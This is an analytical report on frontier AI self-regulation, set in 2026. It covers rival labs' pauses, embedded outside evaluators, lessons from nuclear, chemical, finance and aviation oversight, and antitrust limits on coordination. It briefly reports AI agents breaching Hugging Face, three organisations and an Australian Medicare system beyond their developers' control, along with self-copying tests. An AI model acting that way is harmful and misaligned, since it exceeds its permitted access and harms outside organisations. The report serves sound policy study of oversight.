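### What the rivals did

If the companies were coordinating, one firm's pause should lead another to slow down, or at least depend on the other slowing down. There is little sign of either. The pauses in August came close together, but each company was dealing with incidents involving its own models, and neither appears to have made its pause conditional on the other's.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, the day news came out that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* (2026) gives that release date and lists further releases by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in early October. OpenAI's caution did not lead its closest rival to delay, but Anthropic had presumably planned the launch well before, so the timing doesn't show that it took advantage of that caution.

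Google may have been the next to benefit. It released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was preparing to delay its own. That account is a repost of unclear origin, so the exact number is uncertain.

Amodei called for slower progress on 12 September, and the heads of several rival companies praised him. But Elon Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If he is right, rivals could see that a company had delayed a release, but not that its research had continued. That would be a serious obstacle to any agreement on pace, and competition law may be another.

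Firms also struggle to trust each other when they keep their safety work private. Zhang and colleagues cite reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has tested its models for hacking ability and the capacity to copy themselves but has not published the results. Those tests may have made its models safer, but they can't reassure an American company that DeepSeek is taking care.

### Who told whom, and how fast

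Developers should find it easier to coordinate warnings than delays. Researchers can examine who gave the warnings in the incidents of 2026, when AI agents reached systems outside their developers' control.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI established on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

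Other disclosures took longer. On 30 July Anthropic revealed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). ITPro lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face breach. That case involved the public health scheme Medicare. Agents reached the system in June, and the disclosure came on 10 September, at least ten weeks later. By contrast, OpenAI reported its agent's contact with the outside chatbot within five days.

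A long gap can mean that a developer kept quiet or that it didn't know, and these dates alone don't show which. A reporting deadline would deal with developers that keep quiet. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, as Zhang and colleagues explain. But if the five days start only when the developer learns of the breach, a company that doesn't check its records can take months to report it without missing the deadline. Developers that don't know need better monitoring, and perhaps outsiders who can read the records themselves.

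Publicity seems to have helped coordinate developers. The process started when the victim of the Hugging Face attack noticed it. Anthropic's disclosure came ten days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and ITPro credits that breach with setting off the series of admissions. One company's embarrassment may have prompted others to review their own tests. No developer appears to have said that it privately warned its rivals before telling the public, although members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an agreement for such warnings since 2025.

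### The matching promises on outside evaluators

The developers came closest to coordinated action when they promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of third-party evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. He considered this access the key to verifying any later agreement on pace. Altman publicly promised that OpenAI would do the same.

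Amodei calls his theory of why rivals copy such promises the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the two-firm game, this would add a reward for taking care, and if it were greater than 1, taking care would be the better choice even without a penalty. The evidence for this effect is mostly Amodei's own experience, but Altman's response fits it well.

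The two companies have carried out the promise differently. By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them.

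On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research will have a team of six at the company for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will take six weeks. METR will examine a single large training run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the work but points out that none of the four will do an embedded evaluator's main job of checking whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

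Access to staff is limited too. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not preapproved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the station that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

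Short visits have proved inadequate at least once. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

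Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

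Anthropic's arrangements also have weaknesses. It is paying the consulting company Accenture for evaluations, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* (2026). On the day of that announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking for "meaningfully independent" evaluators that have no other significant commercial business with the developers. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. METR takes no funding from AI companies, but critics have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

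A competitor's example led OpenAI to make a promise within days, and outsiders are now inside both companies. But OpenAI delivered much less than Altman had promised, and nobody could make it deliver the rest. The missing part is the most useful to a rival deciding whether to slow down. METR's study of a single training run at OpenAI may reveal a dangerous model, but Anthropic can't use it to check whether OpenAI is keeping an agreement about pace.

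### A wait of 14 days or 90

Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model that advances the frontier in research to make the next generation more capable. The wait begins when the model finishes training, and safety and security research is exempt. According to Mynavi News, Amodei wants the law to impose a similar wait of about 60 to 90 days on every leading developer and to let an agency extend it.

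The waiting period Amodei wants for all developers is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted alone. Anthropic may be starting with a short trial, but the difference is also what one would expect from a firm that thinks it can wait that long only if its rivals do too. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

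Critics doubt that Amodei is a neutral judge of how fast AI development should go. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition encourages a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he asked everyone to slow down. A leading company may gain from a rule that keeps its rivals behind it. That is a good reason to let someone else decide how long any delay should last, but a company that expects its rivals to carry on would still find it hard to delay voluntarily.

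## What self-regulation achieved in other dangerous industries

Frontier developers have been making safety promises for only about three years, so people on every side of the argument cite evidence from older industries. Bhardwaj recommends the nuclear industry's safety institute as a model, Hassabis and Thomas want something like FINRA, and Amodei would copy the regulation of aircraft. Fewer people propose the chemical industry as a model, but researchers have measured the results of its self-regulation much more thoroughly.

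### Nuclear power

After the accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission concluded that meeting government requirements was not enough, and told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 to do this. It sends inspectors to every American nuclear plant, investigates equipment failures and mistakes, and warns other plants that might have the same problem. It also runs the industry's training academy, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

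INPO has no legal authority. Its inspectors visited each plant about once every 17 months and judged it by stricter standards than the law required, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. Many inspectors were experienced plant operators, including some on loan from other utilities, so they knew where problems were likely to be.

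The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO from the inside for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the source of Bhardwaj's phrase. Rees explains that INPO graded each plant and kept the grades from the public, but its president showed them to the assembled chief executives, company by company. An executive whose plant came last had to face peers who knew about the grade and knew that an accident at that plant could ruin them too.

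The utilities also had financial reasons to listen to INPO. It gives its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-sponsored insurer that covers damage to plants and the cost of replacing lost electricity. Jack Devanney, a blogger who much prefers INPO to the government regulator, claims that it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO. He also points to the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law that requires all reactor owners to help pay the victims of a serious accident at any one reactor.

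INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. Rees's best-known example is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had complained to the plant's owner about poor management for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO followed with a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure helped remove the managers, but only after the NRC had stopped the plant from earning money.

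American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal (2010). This partly reflects safety, because a plant with many faults and emergency shutdowns can't run for long. The industry gives the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) much of the credit.

However, INPO's effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed. The NRC tightened its own rules after the accident. Every utility joined INPO at about the same time, so there is no group of non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* notes that this is a general problem in concentrated industries. Some of the improvement had commercial causes. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulating electricity markets and consolidating plants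 under fewer owners had raised reactors' operating performance by about 10%.

Neither INPO nor the NRC caught everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, counted 14 special inspections that the NRC launched after troubling events in 2010. It blamed many of those events on the plants' owners, and often on the NRC too. A newly arrived executive at the company that owned the Millstone plant in Connecticut described it as about as dysfunctional an organisation as he had ever seen (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2017). In October 1996, the NRC's published ratings still put two of Millstone's three reactors in the middle of the pack.

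The government relied on INPO only a little. In 1982 the NRC cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work, but the NRC kept its programme of about 6,000 ordinary inspections a year. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own. The two organisations still work alongside each other, and the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, includes a section by INPO.

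INPO keeps its reports secret, and it told the auditors that utilities would be less candid if the public could read them. But in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public warning about a safety problem because INPO had already told the industry privately, so the plants' neighbours were not warned. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such warnings regardless. AI developers that share news of incidents only with one another would also leave the public unwarned.

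Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies and the potential for a disaster that would damage them all, but its companies compete more. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), cite Rees's view that government regulation reduced economic competition between nuclear utilities. A utility with a regional monopoly lost few customers by telling another how it had fixed a valve. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's next model would learn things worth billions of dollars, so peer inspection like INPO's would probably have to use outsiders.

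Some evidence suggests that competition need not make nuclear plants less safe. When states deregulated electricity, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete on price. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not get worse after these sales and improved on some measures. But the buyers took over plants that INPO and the NRC already oversaw and that had two decades of safety practice behind them. AI developers would have to build such institutions while competing.

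Nuclear plants are also easier to inspect. Bhardwaj concedes in Live Science that nuclear material is easier to count than algorithms and that a reactor is harder to hide than a model's weights. The insurance link might be easier to copy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes compulsory cover for catastrophic risks, designed so that the leading developers would form a specialised insurer, ideally one they owned together. Each would then lose money if another had an accident, much as the utilities do. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though he says it did not fund the research.

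The oil industry has tried to borrow from INPO. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, a presidential commission, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, said oil companies could learn from INPO, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. The commission wanted chief executives to press their peers to do better, as the nuclear executives had, and thought the industry's new safety body should be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobbying group. But the industry set up its safety centre inside the American Petroleum Institute.

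### Chemicals

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt.

Responsible Care had ten principles and more than 100 recommended practices, but it set no limits on pollution. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the waste-reduction requirement by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check the grades. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme but had never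 done so.

King and Lenox tested the programme with federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 to 160 of the companies were members, but they owned about a third of the plants. The researchers weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size making similar products.

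Members started out dirtier than comparable companies, and in the main comparison they also improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about claiming that membership did harm, but they found no sign that it helped. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that it would probably have made anyway.

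This comparison could miss any improvement that the programme caused among non-members. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, and King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to them. The EPA (2016), the federal environmental agency, notes in a review of voluntary programmes that fear of new regulation can give companies outside a programme the same reason to clean up as its members. It considers the evidence on national voluntary programmes mixed.

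Gamper-Rabindran and Finger raise the more basic objection that companies chose whether to join. If those that expected trouble cutting pollution were keener to join, members would look bad even if the programme worked. To deal with this, they used factors that affect whether a company joins but should not directly affect pollution at a particular plant, such as the regulations facing the company's other plants. In the published study, which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year at the time. An earlier draft with fewer plants had found no average effect on pollution per employee, and an increase of 7–9% only in some versions of the analysis. The studies agree that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution, but their results are less consistent on whether it increased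 pollution.

The same two researchers got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants over the same years and estimates that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15% on the same base. Even the smaller reduction would be worthwhile, since the researchers estimated savings of $180 million a year.

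One plausible reason for the difference is that a company suffers from its own accidents. An explosion stops production, injures employees and makes the news, while few people notice if a plant emits slightly more than it should. A company that already wants to avoid accidents can gain a lot from a good list of precautions. On this reasoning, AI developers would readily share methods for stopping an agent from wrecking a customer's files, but would need more pressure to spend money on reducing dangers that fall mainly on strangers.

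The industry redesigned the programme in 2002, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), and made independent third-party certification compulsory from 2005. Critics had long asked for this, but the measured results are disappointing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. Serious accidents are rare, so that study could have missed a modest improvement.

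A certifier can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing emissions without checking whether emissions fell. The White House accord has a similar weakness because it sets no common standard for its auditors.

*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, found that the harm an accident at one chemical company caused to others grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after Responsible Care was formed. The programme therefore seems to have protected its members' shared reputation without reducing their pollution. This weakens the argument that companies will police one another to protect that reputation, because they may find it cheaper to improve the reputation directly.

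### Finance

FINRA has far more power over its members than either INPO or the chemical association. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, FINRA's largest penalty ever, for misleading customers and for system failures that locked them out of their accounts.

Self-regulation's greatest achievement in the securities industry may be the number of inspections. Investment advisers do much the same work as many brokers but have no self-regulatory organization, so the SEC has to inspect them itself. In 2011 it examined about 8% of them, while the SEC and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organization, together examined more than half of all brokerages. The brokerage industry evidently paid for a level of inspection that Congress had not funded for advisers.

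But frequent inspections do not always find fraud. FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernie Madoff's brokerage and missed his fraud, which he ran through a separate advisory business mostly outside their jurisdiction. They had less excuse for missing the fraud of Allen Stanford, who sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit. A committee of FINRA's own board reported in 2009 that at least five sources had warned the organisation about the certificates over several years.

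The SEC also missed Madoff's fraud. Its inspector general found that the agency received six substantial complaints about him between 1992 and 2008 but never properly checked whether his trades existed. Two overseers who trust the same respected man can make the same mistake, which is a problem for supporters of an SRO for AI, who rely on the government agency to catch what the private body misses.

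FINRA's own public database of brokers and advisers provides a better measure of its everyday performance. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, used it to study everyone in the profession between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit further misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost them found another in the industry within a year. FINRA had the information to identify risky advisers and the power to bar them, yet many kept working.

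According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, sees "little evidence" that FINRA can adequately police brokers even with the SEC overseeing it. Better Markets expects a similar body for AI, with no government agency overseeing it, to be even weaker. FINRA's failures give some support to the first claim, but they don't show that the SEC would have done better with the same money. Nobody can observe the American brokerage industry without FINRA, but the comparison with investment advisers suggests that it would probably have had fewer inspections.

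An AI body would have far fewer people to watch than FINRA, but no equally settled rules to check them against.

### Aviation

Aviation is the strongest example for people who want a regulator. American passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. But the FAA has never checked aircraft by itself. A new airliner needs far more checks than the FAA's staff can carry out, so the law allows the agency to appoint a manufacturer's employees to do many of them on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work while the company was developing the 737 MAX, overseen by an FAA office of about 45 people.

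Boeing had added software to the 737 MAX that could push the nose down automatically if a single sensor indicated it was too high. Faulty readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The US House transportation committee found in its September 2020 report that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA, that some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had failed to pass on safety concerns, and that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own experts. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents with delegated powers said they had experienced undue pressure.

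Boeing was also in a race with Airbus, which had launched a more efficient rival. Boeing promised airlines that pilots would not need expensive simulator training for the new model, and it had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if they did. Describing the software as a minor change helped Boeing keep its promise. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about how the software worked.

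The FAA had the legal power to refuse to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but it did not fully understand what it was approving. After the first crash, the agency estimated that there could be as many as 15 more over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem, yet it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and European regulators followed before the United States did. Countries that would rather rely on American tests of AI models might still want to keep some testers of their own.

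Amodei's plan avoids the most obvious weakness, because government staff or authorised third parties, rather than the developer's employees, would test the models. But those testers would still depend on the developer to tell them what it had built. A company could mislead them, as Boeing misled the FAA, by describing a major new capability as a small update. A regulator with the power to block releases would need enough experts to notice.

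Congress tightened the system in December 2020 without abolishing it. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who do its work, and manufacturers may not interfere with them. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it in place. Investigators mainly blamed Boeing but also criticised the FAA's oversight of the factory.

### When companies report their own violations

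These industries differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which feature explains how well self-regulation worked in each. Research on a single mechanism can help. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has offered reduced penalties to companies that look for their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel have studied which companies accept the offer and whether their commitment to policing themselves is sincere.

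*Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if the authorities had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action. Legal immunity for what they reported also made reporting more likely. "Voluntary" reporting therefore depended a good deal on what the government did.

A company can confess to something minor and change nothing else, so Short and Toffel next asked whether facilities that promised to police themselves improved. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), they used data from 1993 to 2003 on facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, but less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor records, which most needed to change, were also less likely to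 follow through.

The researchers could not assign inspections at random, and regulators may inspect some facilities more often for reasons that also affect how those facilities behave. Still, the results suggest that routine inspection and self-policing work better together than either side of the AI debate tends to assume. They also suggest a weakness in the September accord, which six companies signed while Congress was discussing tougher rules and which does not provide for routine government inspection.

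### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The strongest evidence in this field comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment that tested whether a different arrangement would produce more honest reports.

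The researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group kept the existing audit system. In the other, they assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements without warning. In the second year the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for smoke and dust, when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories responded by polluting less, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

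Random assignment ruled out the possibility that cleaner factories had picked more honest auditors. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the central fund from that of the repeated measurements. The factories also faced a regulator that could close them or cut off their electricity and water. Without that threat, more honest reports might have had much less effect.

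Pollution auditors in Gujarat used a standard instrument to measure chimney emissions against an agreed limit. An evaluator of an AI model has to choose the tests and interpret the results, which leaves more room to favour the developer without saying anything provably false. An evaluator who hopes for another contract may therefore be an even greater problem in AI than in Gujarat. Developers currently choose which evaluators to give access, and under the accord they also choose their auditors.

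### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Self-regulation seems to have worked best in nuclear power, which had few companies, a shared reputation, knowledgeable inspectors, real consequences for the worst performers and a regulator that could close a plant. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program also had a shared reputation but lacked most of the other conditions. The table leaves out aviation, where the FAA delegated checks to a single manufacturer rather than an industry body.

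| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals before 2002 | Brokers | Frontier AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | A few dozen utilities | 130 to 160 companies | More than 3,000 firms | About a dozen developers |
| Shared reputation | Strong, with shared accident costs | Strong | Weaker | Probably growing since the summer's breaches |
| Regular inspection | By INPO | None; companies graded themselves | By FINRA | Partial, at companies that invite evaluators |
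| Expulsion or penalty | Private grades and pressure through insurance | Expulsion, never used | Fines and expulsion | None with much force |
| Regulator in reserve | NRC | Environmental agencies, which did not enforce the programme | SEC | EU and some states; few settled federal powers |
| Little competition between members | Yes | No | No | No |

Frontier AI clearly meets only the first condition. It partly meets the second, since the breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic brought political attention to the whole industry. But customers can tell AI companies apart more easily than Americans could tell chemical companies apart, so a careful developer might expect to gain business from a careless rival's accident. Developers have begun to let inspectors in, and governments could add penalties and a stronger regulator. The last condition would be hard to create, and few people would want AI companies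 to have regional monopolies.

These cases are weak evidence about what would happen in AI. Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and the table contains only three finished cases. Nuclear power has all six, so its record can't show which of them mattered or whether five would have been enough. These industries also weren't chosen at random. INPO became famous because it appeared to succeed, and advocates rarely write about safety institutes that achieved nothing. The measures of success also vary, from the hours a reactor runs to the toxicity of a factory's emissions.

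AI developers could produce more relevant evidence. A common fund could assign evaluators at random to some new models, while companies chose their own evaluators for the rest. A second team could then repeat a sample of the tests without knowing who ran them first. There might be only a few dozen models a year, which is too few to reveal a small bias, but a gap as large as the one in Gujarat would be easy to detect.

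## Whether competition law lets developers coordinate

The main obstacle to coordination between developers is competition law (called antitrust law in the US). Any common fund, test or delay would require rival developers to agree, and some agreements between rivals are illegal. In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down.

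### Why agreements between rivals are suspect

An agreement that sellers see as the answer to a collective-action problem may look like a cartel to buyers. Shop owners who would all like Sundays off could agree to close, but customers who wanted to shop on Sunday would lose out. Car dealers around Detroit once agreed to close their showrooms on Saturdays and some weekday evenings. The FTC ruled in 1989 that the agreement was illegal, and an appeals court largely upheld the ruling.

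The main American competition law is the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court reads this as banning only unreasonable restraints, because a literal reading would outlaw much ordinary business. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains the two ways courts decide what is unreasonable. Some conduct, such as fixing prices, dividing up customers or agreeing to produce less, is illegal in itself ("per se"), and courts will not consider justifications for it. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

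Safety does not clearly count as one of those benefits. An engineering society's code of ethics once forbade members to compete on price, and the society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition experts, one contributor cites the case to argue that the agencies are not allowed to weigh other kinds of benefit against harm to competition. A developer defending a safety agreement would therefore do better to show that the agreement gives customers more reliable products than to show that it prevents a catastrophe.

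The penalties are severe. Executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers who sue can recover three times their losses.

The European Union's equivalent, Article 101 of its main treaty, explicitly covers agreements that limit "technical development". In a discussion of pricing software, Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains that the European Commission need not prove a formal agreement, because a concerted practice or an exchange of information can be enough. EU law does permit some restrictions that promote technical progress, but only if consumers share the benefit and the restriction is indispensable. In 2021, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust any better than the law required.

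### From sharing warnings to slowing down

Sharing threat data is the safest kind of cooperation. If OpenAI tells Anthropic how an agent got past a network filter, Anthropic can close the same gap without learning anything about OpenAI's prices or plans. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, the Justice Department and the FTC said in a 2014 statement that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The same reasoning should apply to most reports of AI incidents. A warning that also revealed what an unreleased model could do, or when it would launch, would be riskier because a rival could use it to plan its own products.

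Competition law less clearly permits the developers' joint effort against copying by Chinese companies, because that effort is partly commercial. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to comment on it directly in April but said his staff were monitoring the area.

Agreeing on common tests is usually lawful too, because a shared standard helps buyers compare products. But courts look closely at who controls the standard. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the fire-safety association that wrote the national electrical code with their supporters, and voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. A maker of plastic conduit sued and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 1988. *The "Safety" Cartel*, by aicentral, points out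 that an AI company that helps set a danger threshold also influences whether its competitors' models pass. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would be easier to defend under competition law if Meta and smaller developers could join it or challenge its tests.

Rivals that share an evaluator need to make sure it does not pass commercial secrets between them. In July an appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino-hotels that had allegedly supplied non-public data to the same pricing software, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). METR has no role in setting prices, but its work at Anthropic and OpenAI will give it information about each company that the other would like to have.

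A court's response to an agreement not to release models that fail a common test is much harder to predict. Each developer could still release as many safe models as it liked, and customers might trust the industry more. But the developers would be jointly withholding a product that people wanted to buy. In 1961 the Supreme Court let the maker of a gas burner sue a trade association that had refused the burner its seal of approval, along with gas companies that would not supply gas for it. Courts have since become more willing to examine the reasons for such arrangements, so they would probably apply the rule of reason to a narrow ban on, say, models that can guide someone through making a biological weapon.

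The developers could lower their legal risk by agreeing only on the test, publishing the scores and letting each company decide whether to release its model. However, a company whose model failed could still release it, so the agreement would no longer solve the collective-action problem.

An agreement to slow development carries the most legal risk. Companies compete by improving their models, so a limit on improvement can hurt buyers much as a limit on production does. Holland & Knight warns that a safety justification is unlikely to save the agreement if a court sees it as a bare restriction on output. Amodei has suggested limits on computing power, on the design of training runs and on the use of AI to improve AI, and rivals could break the law by agreeing to any of these.

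In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, accusing them of agreeing to hold back pollution-control devices, and they settled without admitting guilt. An agreement among AI developers to slow down would delay a danger rather than a safeguard. That might persuade a judge to apply the rule of reason, but the engineers' case suggests that the developers could still lose.

Competition law lets a company slow down on its own. Anthropic's six-week delay is lawful if Anthropic chose it independently, and Holland & Knight notes that a developer can let in outside evaluators without coordinating with anyone.

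### The argument over an exemption

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a request for official guidance that Anthropic made to the government in 2024. In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei went further, asking the government to mediate talks between developers or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026).

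Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, told an audience in Washington that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He meant that the leading companies could get costly rules that keep new competitors out, along with permission to compete less among themselves. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that he doubted the companies' sincerity. But a company that feared a race would want both measures just as much as one that hoped for a cartel, so the request is poor evidence of motive.

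Two of the Biden administration's competition officials also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan said existing laws could deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said of legitimate cooperation on safety and security that "the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". He is probably right about cooperation on warnings and tests. But his remark doesn't show that developers could legally agree to slow down, which is what makes an exemption valuable, and he appears to regard such an agreement as close to a cartel.

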